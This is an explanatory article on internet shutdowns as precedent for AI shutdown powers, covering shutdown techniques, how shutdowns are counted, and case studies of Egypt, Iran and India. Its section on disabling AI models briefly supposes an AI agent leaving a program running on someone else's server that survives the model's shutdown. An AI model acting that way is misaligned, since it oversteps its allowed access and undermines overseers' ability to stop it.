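# Internet shutdowns and kill-switch powers as precedent for AI shutdown authority

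## What internet shutdowns are and how they are carried out

An internet shutdown occurs when an authority orders or causes a deliberate disruption of internet or mobile service that makes it unusable for a population, a place or a period. Governments have imposed shutdowns during protests, coups, elections, wars and school exams. A shutdown can take a whole country offline for weeks or stop a single messaging app for a morning. People often call the power to do this a kill switch, and the United States debated an "internet kill switch" between 2009 and 2011. In 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain proposed comparable powers over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In June of that year, a US order led Anthropic to take two of its models offline worldwide.

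The two main counts of internet shutdowns both start from the definition used by #KeepItOn, an international coalition of campaign groups and researchers. It defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes communications "inaccessible or effectively unusable" for a population or within a location. This includes throttling, which means slowing a service until it is of little use. The definition does not strictly require a government to cause the disruption, so one caused by a hacker group can qualify.

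Shutdowns are harder to distinguish from ordinary censorship. In *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns*, a technical guide for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, Björksten (2022) separates the two by what the blocked platform is mainly used for. Blocking WhatsApp or Facebook is a shutdown, because people use them to talk to each other, while blocking Wikipedia or a newspaper is censorship. This distinction is workable, but not everyone follows it. A brief from the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, treats all content blocking as separate from shutdowns, yet the organisation's shutdown tracker includes some blocked platforms.

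### Breaking the chain

The internet consists of many separately run networks that exchange traffic. A message from a phone in Kampala travels by radio to a tower, through the operator's network, out through an international gateway, and across foreign networks to a server. Every shutdown method breaks this route somewhere, but the methods differ a good deal in whose help they need.

Operators can cut off internet access by changing how traffic is routed. Through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), every network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on until routers all over the world have a path to those addresses. When an operator withdraws its announcements, the paths disappear and traffic can't reach the addresses, although every cable and server still works. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites,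 accidentally withdrew the announcements for some of its customers, as Tuber and Trumic recount in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*. Operators can also leave the announcements up and set their routers to discard the traffic on arrival, which engineers call null routing.

The networks that run a country's international gateways can disconnect it just by changing their routing settings. During a coup attempt in January 2019, about three quarters of Gabon's address space went offline this way, and the shutdown lasted 28 hours. Björksten rates the method as simple and effective for a whole country but poor for anything smaller, because many routing protocols are designed to find a way around breaks. The change also takes time to spread and to undo, and it can disrupt traffic in other countries.

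Some of the largest recent blackouts appear to have used filtering instead of route withdrawal. Blackouts began in Iran on 8 January and 28 February 2026, and both times most of the country's addresses in IPv4, the older and still dominant format, stayed announced. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) infers that the authorities used equipment inside the country to drop nearly everything except traffic between approved users and approved sites, an exception that route withdrawal can't make.

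Where most people go online by phone, switching off mobile data comes close to switching off the internet. An operator can disable data across its network or only at the towers in one district, and leave voice calls and fixed lines running. The authority ordering a shutdown relies on the operators, which work under its licences, to carry it out. On 5 January 2026, Ugandan authorities were still calling predictions of a shutdown false. On 13 January, two days before a presidential election, the Uganda Communications Commission instructed mobile operators to suspend public internet access from 6 p.m. Cloudflare reports that traffic at the exchange where Ugandan networks swap data fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. Part of the service returned on 17 January, after the incumbent had won, and the commission announced full restoration on 26 January.

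Blocking a single platform requires more selective tools. To open a site, a phone first looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS), normally on a server run by the user's internet provider. A government can require providers to return false answers for, say, WhatsApp. This method needs every provider to cooperate, the results tend to be patchy, and users can often get around the block by choosing a different DNS server. Filtering appliances, which sit in the path of the traffic and drop it according to its address or site name, are more reliable. Deep packet inspection also examines what the traffic contains, which helps it detect some connections that people have disguised to get past simpler filters.

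Nationwide filtering requires expensive equipment, installed either on the country's backbone or at every provider, and continuing help from the vendor to run it. Björksten points out that governments often justify the purchase by citing the need to block child sexual abuse material and criminal sites. Once installed, the same equipment can block a messaging app or all internet traffic.

Throttling, which slows connections rather than cutting them off, can use much the same tools. *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Access Now's annual survey by Rosson and Anthonio, reports that Togo's authorities slowed the internet from nine in the morning until midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September 2025, after anti-government protests. Throttling is hard for outsiders to prove because a throttled network looks like a bad one.

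Some shutdown methods don't require a telecoms operator's cooperation. In the early months of Syria's uprising, the authorities often cut the electricity in districts where a protest was due. In Malawi in May 2019, someone attacked fibre-optic cables with an axe while officials were transmitting election results. Radio jamming can drown out mobile and satellite signals, and a flood of junk traffic, which criminals sell as a service, can bring down a platform. Björksten lists deniability and the avoidance of legal procedure among the attractions of these methods. Satellite internet has made them more relevant, since its gateway may be outside the country. Rosson and Anthonio found 14 shutdowns aimed at low-orbit satellite services in 2025, up from four the year before, and the tactics they describe include jamming and seizing users' terminals.

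### What the counts measure

Access Now and the coalition documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024. The Internet Society recorded 916 events in 61 countries from 2019 to 2025. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), based on an audit of that dataset, reports that 70.8% of the events lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days. Among national shutdowns, 83.1% ended within a day. Platform blocks are the exception, and those still in force have a median duration of more than 900 days.

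These totals seem inconsistent at first because the Internet Society's 916 events average about 131 a year, less than half the number Access Now found in 2025.

Much of the gap comes from what each organisation counts as a shutdown. Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* includes any attributable disruption of more than an hour, including throttling, local cuts, and damage from airstrikes, cyberattacks and fuel embargoes. It also counts a continuing shutdown, such as a long platform block, again in every calendar year. Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* is stricter. It requires that the event remove access for a significant group of people, excludes outages due to malicious activity, and counts a blocked service only if the block is nationwide and the service is among the country's ten most popular. Access Now lists a shutdown in the United States in 2025, while the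 Internet Society lists none in North America in seven years.

For school exams, the Internet Society has the higher count, with 59 shutdowns in 2025 to Access Now's 11. The reason seems to be that Access Now roughly counts decisions, while the Internet Society comes closer to counting outages. If a government decides once to cut the internet throughout an exam period, Access Now records one instance, however many mornings the cuts cover. Iraq's six instances in 2025 cover 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. Ohlsen, in *Natural disasters and government interference*, reports ten cuts in Sudan between 13 and 23 April 2026, each about three and a half hours long, which Access Now would probably count as one shutdown. Decisions are the better unit for a study of legal powers, since they are what a law can constrain.

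Neither total measures how much connectivity people lost, because a two-hour cut in one town and a ten-month blackout of a province can each count as one shutdown. Secrecy also lowers a country's figure. India's is high partly because courts have required the authorities to publish their orders, while Myanmar's military has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody has documented. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* reports that emerging information points to hundreds or even thousands of disruptions across Russia in 2025, but the dataset so far includes only 17. Given an omission of that size, the rise from 304 to 313 is too small to treat as a trend.

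Shutdowns can also be hard to tell from accidents. When a power failure hit Tanzania in June 2026, Ohlsen found that the traffic pattern was nearly identical to that of the government's election blackout the previous October. Providers in Kenya blamed undersea cables for an outage during the 2024 protests, although the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre still consider a deliberate shutdown likely. An official admission would settle such cases, but authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns of 2025.

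### What disabling an AI model would mean

A trained AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them. Running the model to produce answers or actions is called inference, which requires racks of specialised chips for the largest models. An order to "shut down" such a model could mean several things.

The mildest form of shutdown is to end user access. The operator closes accounts or refuses requests from a given country, while the model can keep running for the company's own staff or for exempted customers. Stopping inference goes further, because the operator halts every running copy and the model produces nothing for anyone, including the company's engineers. This is easy to reverse because the weights are still in storage. It also doesn't undo what the model has already done. If an AI agent has left an ordinary program running on somebody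 else's server, that program keeps running.

Deleting the weights is the drastic option, and it is final only if the operator finds every copy, including backups. An authority that mainly fears theft might prefer to secure the weights on isolated machines that very few people can access. The model could then still be studied, or restarted if the order turns out to be a mistake.

How much a shutdown order can achieve depends on who holds the model's weights. Users reach a hosted model through its operator's servers, so the operator can cut them off, much as a telecoms company can switch off mobile data. If cloud companies also run copies in their own data centres, the order has to cover them too. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without permission. The developer can close its own service and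 take down the download page, but it cannot recall copies that others already have. The same applies to a hosted model whose weights have leaked.

### Authority, capability and five questions

The phrase "kill switch" is used for both shutdown authority and shutdown capability, but an actor often has one without the other. Shutdown authority is the legal power to order that a network or an AI system be disabled or restricted. Shutdown capability is the technical means of doing it. Whoever cut Malawi's cables with an axe had the capability but presumably not the authority. A government may have legal authority over a foreign satellite service but no gateway to close, and open-weight models would leave it in much the same position. The developer of a hosted model already has the capability, with or without a statute.

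A law can also create the capability for shutdowns by requiring a company to build and maintain the means to carry them out. Such requirements deserve more suspicion than they tend to get. As the filtering boxes show, equipment bought for a narrow purpose remains available to later officials with other purposes, and having it in place makes the next order easier to give. Its use is then restrained only by the legal rules for the order itself, and the cases differ on five questions about those rules.

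1. Who may order the shutdown? It might be a president, a regulator, a court, an army or a local police chief, and the law may or may not name one.
2. On what trigger, meaning the event or finding that the law requires beforehand? "Public safety" is a much looser trigger than a documented attack in progress.
3. How is it carried out? This covers which companies have to act, whether they can refuse, and whether the method can stay within the place or service at issue.
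4. Who reviews it? A court that can lift an order while it is in force offers more than one that rules on it years later.
5. How does it end? An order may have an expiry, a date on which it lapses unless someone renews it, or it may last until the person who gave it decides otherwise.

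## Egypt in 2011 and Iran since 2019: cutting everyone off, then choosing who stays connected

In January 2011 Egypt's government tried to stop mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak by having telecoms companies cut off a country of 80 million people. Hatem Dweidar, who ran Vodafone's Egyptian business, later said that security officials had summoned the mobile operators on 23 January, two days before the first big demonstration, and told them that the security situation required a suspension of service. On the 25th, according to Egypt Independent, an English-language news site in Cairo, the authorities ordered Vodafone to cut coverage in Tahrir Square.

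Egypt's internet went down on the night of 27 January. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the shutdown from public archives of routing announcements. At 20:00 GMT, networks abroad had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. A few blocks were withdrawn over the next two hours. Then, from 22:12, just after midnight in Cairo, about 2,500 disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 23:30 only 176 were left. The main Egyptian networks seem to have dropped out one after another, which would fit separate companies acting on the same order. But routers delay some messages and their clocks are not synchronized, so Dainotti and colleagues decline to infer the sequence of decisions.

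Egypt was easy to disconnect. Only a few companies had international links, and most of the undersea cables led to a single building, the Ramses Exchange, the main connection point of the state-controlled telecoms company.

The shutdown also affected the state itself. Cowie's *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011), published that night by Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, lists government offices among the customers that lost their connections, along with banks, schools and embassies. The fibre routes that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt seemed unaffected.

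One provider stayed online. Dainotti and colleagues don't name it, but its 83 address blocks match the 83 that Renesys listed for Noor Group, whose customers included the stock exchange and two large banks. People speculated at the time that the government had spared Noor to keep those customers online. That is the most likely reason, although Renesys said it didn't know, and many other banks were cut off. The exemption ended at 20:46 GMT on 31 January, when all of Noor's routes disappeared almost simultaneously.

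On 28 January the government also told all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone restored voice calls the next morning, but text messaging stayed off for much longer. On 3 February Vodafone's chief executive, Vittorio Colao, said that texting would return "when we are authorized to restore it", as MercoPress (2011) reported.

For several days, while subscribers could not send texts, the authorities sent their own over the same networks. AP's report *Vodafone* describes one that its reporter in Egypt received on 30 January, which called on "honest and loyal men" to confront "traitors and criminals" and listed its sender as "Vodafone". Another urged people to attend a rally for Mubarak. Vodafone said that the government had written the messages and that emergency powers in the law obliged all three mobile operators to send them. NDN's *Vodafone "Forced" to Send Pro-Government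 Messages in Egypt* (2011) reproduces a statement in which the company protested that such messages should be "clearly attributable".

The routes began to return at 09:29 GMT on 2 February, and more than 2,500 blocks were back within half an hour. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

### Article 67 and the court case

Vodafone defended its compliance on 28 January by saying that Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to issue the order and that "we are obliged to comply with it". The Los Angeles Times' *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service* (2011) carried the statement in full.

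The power came from Article 67 of the *Egypt Telecommunication Regulation Law* (2003), which lets "the State competent authorities" take over the administration of any operator's network and call up the staff who run it. They may do this after a natural disaster, during a general mobilisation, or in "any other cases concerning National Security". The article covers taking control of networks but doesn't mention switching them off.

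In practice the power has reached further than its wording. Vodafone later published a summary of Egyptian law, which is reproduced in the Global Network Initiative's *CLFR*, an online guide to national telecoms laws. On Vodafone's reading, control under Article 67 extends to shutting down an operator's entire network. The regulator can suspend the licence of an operator that refuses, and no judge oversees how it uses its powers, though operators can claim compensation for their losses under Article 68. The government also determines what counts as national security, so that condition hardly limits it. This explains how officials could demand a suspension on 23 January, before the protests had started.

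Vodafone also argued that the authorities could have closed the network themselves, and that service then "would have taken much longer to restore", according to Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011). The argument is self-serving but plausible, because Article 67 would have given the state control of Vodafone's engineers as well as its equipment. Refusing probably wouldn't have prevented the shutdown, though it might have delayed it or embarrassed the government.

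After Mubarak fell, a lawyer sued, arguing that the mobile operators had broken their contracts when customers needed them most and that the cut violated the constitution's guarantee of private communications. In May 2011 an administrative court ordered Mubarak to pay 200 million Egyptian pounds, his interior minister Habib al-Adly 300 million and his prime minister Ahmed Nazif 40 million, as Egypt Independent's *Mubarak, ministers to pay fines for communications blackout in revolution* reported. The fines totaled about $91 million. The ruling was the first by a court against Mubarak since his removal. It held the three men liable for damaging the national economy, and the money was to go to the treasury rather than to the people they had cut off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mubarak, other former Egypt officials fined $91 million for blocking cellphones, Internet* (2011).

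The treasury also lost the award on 24 March 2018, when the Supreme Administrative Court annulled it in a ruling that Enterprise's *Administrative Court overturns ruling against Mubarak, Nazif, Adly over 2011 telecom shutdown* (2018) describes as final. The judges relied on a criminal court's earlier finding that the decision to cut communications was correct and involved no misuse of power. They also cited witnesses who had spoken of "hidden hands" and of Israeli and American elements trying to destabilise the country. Some of the evidence that the cut was necessary came from National Security Agency officers, who belonged to the security apparatus that had wanted the shutdown. Egypt Independent's *Supreme Court clears Mubarak, Adly, Nazif over communications blackout during 2011 revolt* reported the court's conclusion that nobody owed compensation because the decision was lawful and free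 of error.

Article 67 also remained in force after the revolution. Egypt Independent reported that Amr Badawy, the head of the regulator, said the emergency powers would probably survive any reform of the law because the country needs them in wartime. In 2015 the free-expression groups AFTE and ARTICLE 19 (2015) were still calling for an urgent review of the law that was the legal basis for the 2011 cuts.

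### Iran's second network

Egypt's government needed several companies to act. Iran's operators get most of their international connectivity from the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), so the state can cut off nearly all of them at TIC's gateway without asking each one. A smaller gateway, run by a research institute, mainly serves universities.

Iran has built the National Information Network, a state-run domestic network, behind the gateways. Banks, government systems and local messaging apps can run on it, so they no longer have to stop working when the foreign links are down. Officials present the network as a matter of cybersecurity and digital sovereignty.

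*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) traces how the method changed. In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran cut off nearly all internet access for about six days. This shutdown partly resembled Egypt's. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used routing records to show that the share of Iranian address blocks visible abroad fell from 85.1% to 54.7%, leaving about 440 blocks missing. But the cut varied between providers, and some people could still use the domestic network.

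In September 2022, after the death of Mahsa Amini set off nationwide protests, Iran's authorities switched off mobile networks at night for about two weeks, roughly 100 hours in total. They left fixed lines running, and Aceto and colleagues say they did so to limit the economic and political damage.

During the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran used filters at its internet gateway to cut international traffic by about 90%, while selected domestic services kept working. The government said it was deterring Israeli cyberattacks. Because Iran's networks kept announcing their routes, the country looked normal to anyone who monitored only routing, and millions of people kept some access to the outside world through circumvention tools.

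### The blackouts of 2026

The first blackout of 2026 was less selective, at least at first. Local cuts and throttling had affected commercial districts and protest areas in Tehran and several other cities since 29 December 2025. On the evening of 8 January, internet traffic across the country fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours. The authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines and even the privileged SIM cards that normally keep favoured users connected. Aceto and colleagues judge the isolation worse than during the 2025 war. This suggests that a government able to exempt its own users from a shutdown may still cut them off if it is frightened enough.

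Service returned briefly on 18 January, then more steadily on 25 and 26 January. It came back under an allowlist (more commonly called a "whitelist"), with the gateway blocking everything except approved services or users. Filterwatch, a project that documents Iranian censorship, found Google, Gmail, ChatGPT, GitHub, PlayStation and Google Maps among the approved services. WhatsApp, which had generally worked before the shutdown, was now blocked. Traffic recovered to only about a quarter of its earlier level.

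This lasted about a month. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the authorities cut the country off again, citing espionage, surveillance and cyberattacks. Both sides declared a ceasefire on 8 April, but the shutdown continued for another 48 days. Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout* reported that NetBlocks, an internet monitoring group, counted 88 days (2,093 hours) and called it the longest national shutdown on record, excluding North Korea, which never really connected. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 days, because in their data the full collapse came on 1 March.

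The blackout ended on 26 May, a day after President Masoud Pezeshkian said he had ordered access restored. He has only partial control over internet access. The central body is the Supreme Council for Cyberspace, whose political, judicial, intelligence and religious members disagree about how much of the outside world Iranians should see, and the supreme leader has final authority over the system. Tawfeeq and Karimi (2026), in *Iranians emerge online with skepticism and defiance after months of blackout*, reported at the time that it was unclear whether anyone would fully enforce the president's order.

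How much of Iran's internet access came back depends on the measure. On 27 May, NetBlocks put connectivity, the ability of devices to connect, at about 86% of its earlier level. The network analysis firm Kentik put traffic, which is closer to actual use, at about 40%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026).

A third measure, a daily count of the machines in Iran that respond to internet scans, was wrong. It rose from about 935,000 before the January shutdown to 3.34 million in June, despite two blackouts. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka investigated the additional responses and found that a device at Iran's gateway was forging most of them, including some from addresses that no machine can hold. The same forgeries made the count rise sevenfold in April and May, when almost nothing had been reconnected. Anyone checking from abroad whether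 a shutdown has ended should probably not rely on a single measurement.

Iran has been back online since May, but with less access than before. NetBlocks found new limits on messaging services and app stores, according to the Zambian Observer's *Iran’s internet returns under tighter restrictions, NetBlocks says*. In late June, users told Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, that speeds had fallen further and that Instagram and TikTok were hard to reach even through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's traffic from the filters. The most recent account, Novak's *Iran Regime’s Internet Restrictions Threaten Universities, Scientific Progress, and Young People’s Future* (6 November 2026), describes continuing restrictions and rising prices. The site that published it strongly opposes the government, so it is weak evidence of how severe the restrictions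 are, but it fits the earlier reports.

### Access by permission

Selective exemption means shutting down a network for the public while keeping it open for chosen users or services. Egypt did this crudely in 2011, when the internet provider Noor Group stayed online and the government could still send text messages. Iran has built a system with several levels of access. Most people get the domestic network and whatever foreign services the authorities have approved. Those who can afford it buy VPNs, and a few risk arrest by using smuggled Starlink satellite terminals. Tawfeeq and Karimi report that some government-approved users keep the open internet.

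Since mid-January, businesses in Iran have been able to apply for international internet access through a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce. Applicants must prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to "misuse" the connection. The pledge gives officials a reason to withdraw access later. The fixed address links applicants' online activity to their names, so they must accept surveillance to get online, whereas an ordinary blackout gives the authorities no information about the people it cuts off.

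Outsiders can't measure much of this. In early April, 96.9% of Iran's announced address blocks gave no reply to probes from five cities abroad. The networks that stayed visible through the worst weeks were mostly infrastructure, such as the core systems of the largest mobile operator, hosting companies, the state backbone and TIC's own gateway. The University of Tehran and Sharif University had no visible machines on at least 12 of 14 days. Some of the visible networks were never behind the gateway, so their visibility doesn't prove that the state chose to keep them connected. ArvanCloud, a large Iranian hosting and delivery company, receives about 98% of its routes through other countries, and one Iranian video company kept 5 of its 15 address blocks reachable because a British firm carried them. Journalists and people inside Iran have reported that officials and approved users stayed online,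 but their reports don't establish how many.

Iran's exemptions shift the harm of a shutdown onto people with less influence. In Egypt, the government offices and banks that lost service had good reason to want it back, and some could say so to the people who had ordered the cut. In Iran, an official with a working connection doesn't feel the blackout, and a merchant who has obtained a permit has something to lose by complaining. The state can also keep watching, organising and publishing while its opponents can't reply.

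It is harder to show that selective access prolonged the 2026 blackout. It lasted 88 days, about sixteen times as long as Egypt's, but Iran was at war for part of that time, and Mubarak was losing power when Egypt's internet came back. The 48 days after the ceasefire are better evidence, because the shutdown continued even though the emergency the government had cited was largely over.

Even with exemptions, the economic harm from a shutdown places some restraint on the government. An exempted shop can't sell to customers who are offline, and online sellers told reporters that the domestic apps had far smaller audiences than Instagram. Iranian officials admitted that the blackout had deepened the economic crisis, and public pressure to end it was growing by the time Pezeshkian gave his order.

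## India: a written procedure and hundreds of orders

India has a written procedure for internet shutdowns that specifies who can sign an order, requires them to record their reasons, limits how long the order lasts and provides for review by a committee. India has also had more documented shutdowns than any other country. Access Now counts 920 since 2016, including 65 in 2025. Egypt and Iran had few rules limiting officials, so India is a better test of whether a procedure restrains officials who use the power often.

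### From magistrates' orders to the 2017 rules

Before 2017, Indian officials often ordered shutdowns under section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a general power with no provisions specific to telecoms. It let a district magistrate, who is an administrator and not a judge, issue an urgent order to prevent a feared riot or danger to life, usually by banning gatherings. An order lasted up to two months, and the state government could extend it.

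The Indian Telegraph Act of 1885 contained a more specific power. Section 5(2) allowed a government to stop messages only during a public emergency or in the interest of public safety, and only for a purpose listed in the Act, such as state security or public order. But until 2017, no procedure existed for using this power to cut off a whole district.

In August 2017, India's Department of Telecommunications issued a written procedure for shutdowns, the *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017*. Normally, only a home secretary, the top civil servant in the central or a state home ministry, could order a suspension. In unavoidable circumstances, a senior official authorised by the home secretary could issue the order, but it lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours. Every order had to include reasons, and a committee of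 three other senior officials had to meet within five working days to record whether the order was lawful.

These rules moved the decision to a much more senior official, but they did not require anyone to publish the orders. The committee had no power to cancel an order it found unlawful. The rules also set no time limit, although even the magistrates' orders had one.

### Eighteen months in Kashmir

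On the night of 4 August 2019, the authorities cut mobile phones, landlines and the internet in Jammu and Kashmir, then India's only Muslim-majority state and the scene of an armed insurgency since 1989. The next day the central government revoked the state's special constitutional status. The authorities restored landlines in stages over the next few weeks, and calls for mobile customers on monthly contracts in mid-October. Most people in the Kashmir Valley had no mobile data until late January 2020, when they got a 2G connection to about 300 approved websites. Iran would use a similar allowlist six years later.

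The authorities dropped the allowlist in March 2020 but kept mobile data in Kashmir at 2G speeds, which are too slow for most video or online teaching. Outside two districts, this throttling lasted until 5 February 2021, through most of the first year of the pandemic.

The government had reason to expect violence in August 2019. Three years earlier, dozens of people had died in months of clashes in the Valley after security forces killed a popular militant commander. The foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said he knew of no way to cut off militants and their handlers while keeping the internet open for everyone else. This is a serious argument for the first days, when officials can't quickly tell one user from another, but it is much weaker for the fifteenth month, when militants had phone calls and slow data like everybody else.

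Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the blockade in the Supreme Court (Scroll, *Supreme Court seeks Centre's response on protocol for internet shutdowns during examinations*). The government gave the judges only a sample of its orders, saying it would be difficult to produce them all. The court ruled on 10 January 2020, five months into the shutdown.

The judgment, *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India*, is still the main limit on shutdowns in Indian law. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, an analysis of the later rules, summarises its central holdings. The Constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, so a suspension has to be proportionate. Officials may suspend access only if it is necessary and unavoidable, and they must first consider whether something less intrusive would work. The judges also tied "public emergency", the trigger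 for a suspension, to events that might involve a "widespread risk" of injury or destruction. They required the authorities to publish their orders so that people could challenge them.

The court held that an indefinite suspension is unlawful and told the review committees to re-examine each continuing order within seven working days, but it didn't set a maximum length. The government later limited each order to 15 days, in an amendment that the Department of Telecommunications' *Gazette Notifications* dates to 10 November 2020.

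The court told the authorities to review their own orders and withdraw any that failed the test. It didn't decide whether Kashmir's shutdown was lawful, and it didn't order the service back on. It also took no view on whether internet access is itself a fundamental right, because nobody had argued the point.

In spring 2020, journalists and others went back to the court to ask it to restore 4G. In May the judges referred the question to a special committee of the union home secretary, the telecoms secretary and the chief secretary of Jammu and Kashmir. All three worked for the governments that had imposed the restrictions, and 4G didn't return for another nine months. Bhasin's case therefore established principles for later cases but didn't restore her own newspaper's connection.

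### Compliance after the judgment

States seem to have often broken the judgment's publication rule, which is the easiest part to check. In 2022 a lawyer for the Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital-rights group, told the Supreme Court that several states weren't publishing their orders. The Foundation for Media Professionals made the same complaint in 2023 and asked the court to enforce its ruling. The judges refused, saying they couldn't reopen a finished case and that the Constitution already obliges all authorities to act in aid of the court. They added that "there can be situations and situations" and that a blanket order might not be proper, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court refuses to monitor adherence to ruling on internet shutdowns*.

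The refusal left people to challenge each shutdown separately, usually in a state's high court. That is a poor remedy when an order lasts a day or two and nobody has published it.

Litigants raised a related complaint about the review committees, whose findings were also missing from the public record. In January 2024 the Supreme Court of India (2024) said provisionally that the committees could keep their deliberations private but had to publish their orders. The government's lawyer asked for two weeks. At a hearing on 23 February, the applicants' lawyer told the court that the review orders still weren't being published. These claims come from one side, not an audit, but in its reported answer in January the government addressed what it had to publish and did not say it had published everything.

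Parliament's standing committee on information technology had reached similar conclusions in 2021. It found that neither the telecoms department nor the home ministry kept records of shutdowns, so the central government couldn't say how many there had been. According to PRS Legislative Research, the committee recommended a public database of shutdowns, definitions of "public emergency" and "public safety", uniform guidelines for the states, and the inclusion of retired judges and eminent citizens on the review committees. It also cited Bihar as a good example, because the state's guidelines treat a shutdown as a last resort and exempt some services, such as banking and railways. In February 2023 the committee was still asking the two ministries to make the states follow the existing rules and the court's guidelines.

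Officials could also extend a shutdown without breaking a time limit by issuing consecutive orders. Hindustan Times reports Access Now's finding that Jammu and Kashmir had at least 49 disruptions in 2022, including 16 consecutive orders for three-day shutdowns. Those orders cover 48 days in total, though each was well under the 15-day limit.

Manipur, a state on the border with Myanmar, followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Fighting between the Meitei majority and the Kuki-Zo hill communities broke out on 3 May 2023, and within two days the state government had cut mobile data and broadband. It renewed the shutdown in short orders, often of five days. Broadband returned in late July, but only for customers who accepted a fixed internet address, gave up Wi-Fi sharing and VPNs, and signed an undertaking. Businesses in Tehran faced close to the same conditions in 2026. Mobile data came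 back on 23 September, but three days later the government cut it again because photographs of two murdered students were circulating. It stayed off in most of the state until December. Further local shutdowns followed in 2024 and 2025.

The case for some restriction was stronger in Manipur than almost anywhere else in India. The conflict killed more than 200 people, and both sides were spreading rumours and images that could provoke revenge. But the shutdown kept evidence from the public. On 4 May 2023 a mob paraded two Kuki women naked, and a video of it didn't become widely known until 19 July. Police made their first arrest the next day. The blackout probably wasn't the only reason the arrest took so long, since police had received a complaint in May, but public outrage appears to have made them act.

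### One order under the current rules

Parliament replaced the 1885 Act with the Telecommunications Act of December 2023. Greater Kashmir (2024) reported that the shutdown power, now in section 20, would take effect on 26 June 2024. According to the official text on India Code, the government's online collection of statutes, section 20 keeps the old two-part trigger almost unchanged. A government still needs a public emergency or a public-safety interest, plus a listed purpose for which suspension is "necessary or expedient". "Expedient" is much looser than the "necessary and unavoidable" test in *Bhasin*. Section 20 does not define the two trigger terms, although Parliament had the committee's request for definitions.

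The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* set out the procedure and took effect that November. Suppose police in a state capital expect a riot and want mobile data turned off from noon on a Monday.

The state's home secretary must sign a written order. If that isn't feasible, a senior official with prior authorisation can sign, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it by noon on Tuesday. Whoever signs must first consider whether any other reasonable means would achieve the aim. The order must state its reasons, define the area and the type of service, and set a duration of no more than 15 days. The government must publish it, though the rules don't specify where or how soon.

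A police officer of at least superintendent rank then sends the order to the phone company's "nodal officer", an employee each company must appoint to "receive and implement" such orders. The company has no say in deciding whether the order is justified.

The home secretary's office must send a copy of the order to the state's review committee by noon on Tuesday. The committee's members are the chief secretary (the state's most senior civil servant), the law secretary, and a secretary from a department other than the home department. They have until Saturday to meet and record whether the order complies with the Act. If they think it doesn't, they may now set it aside, a power the 2017 rules did not give them.

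This is an improvement on paper, but in practice the committee can miss a whole shutdown, because an order for four days or less can expire before its members have to meet, leaving them nothing to set aside. For longer shutdowns, the committee isn't independent enough. The chief secretary outranks the home secretary and could overrule a careless order, but all three members serve the government that wanted it. PRS Legislative Research also doubts that the committees have time for close scrutiny, because they review interception orders too. In 2014 the home ministry said that the central government alone issued 7,500 to 9,000 interception orders a month.

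The rules also let a home secretary sign a new order when the 15 days run out, so the limit mainly forces officials to make the decision again. Nor do the rules require the committee to publish its findings. PRS Legislative Research pointed out this omission in the August 2024 draft, citing the Supreme Court's view from that year, but the government left it in the final text.

Section 21 of the Act, which could matter more than any of this, lets the central government suspend any telecoms service in the interest of national security or friendly relations with other countries, or in the event of war. The government made the 2024 rules under section 20, so their 15-day limit, publication duty and committee would not apply to a suspension under section 21. Section 23 lets the central government make companies transmit specific messages in the public interest, much as Egypt made Vodafone do in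 2011.

### Why the count has fallen

India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, its fewest since 2017, according to The Wire's summary of Access Now's annual report. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) puts India's share of the world total at 63% in 2020, 41% in 2022 and 21% in 2025, when Myanmar had more shutdowns. The drop in share exaggerates the change in India because shutdowns also increased elsewhere. Access Now counted 84 Indian shutdowns in 2022, so the number fell by less than a quarter over the next three years while the share almost halved.

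The count fell from 84 in 2024 to 65 in the first full year of the 2024 rules, which gives some support to the idea that the courts and the new rules may have caused the decline. But the count had also fallen to 84 in 2022, only to rise to 116 in 2023, the year of Manipur's long blackout.

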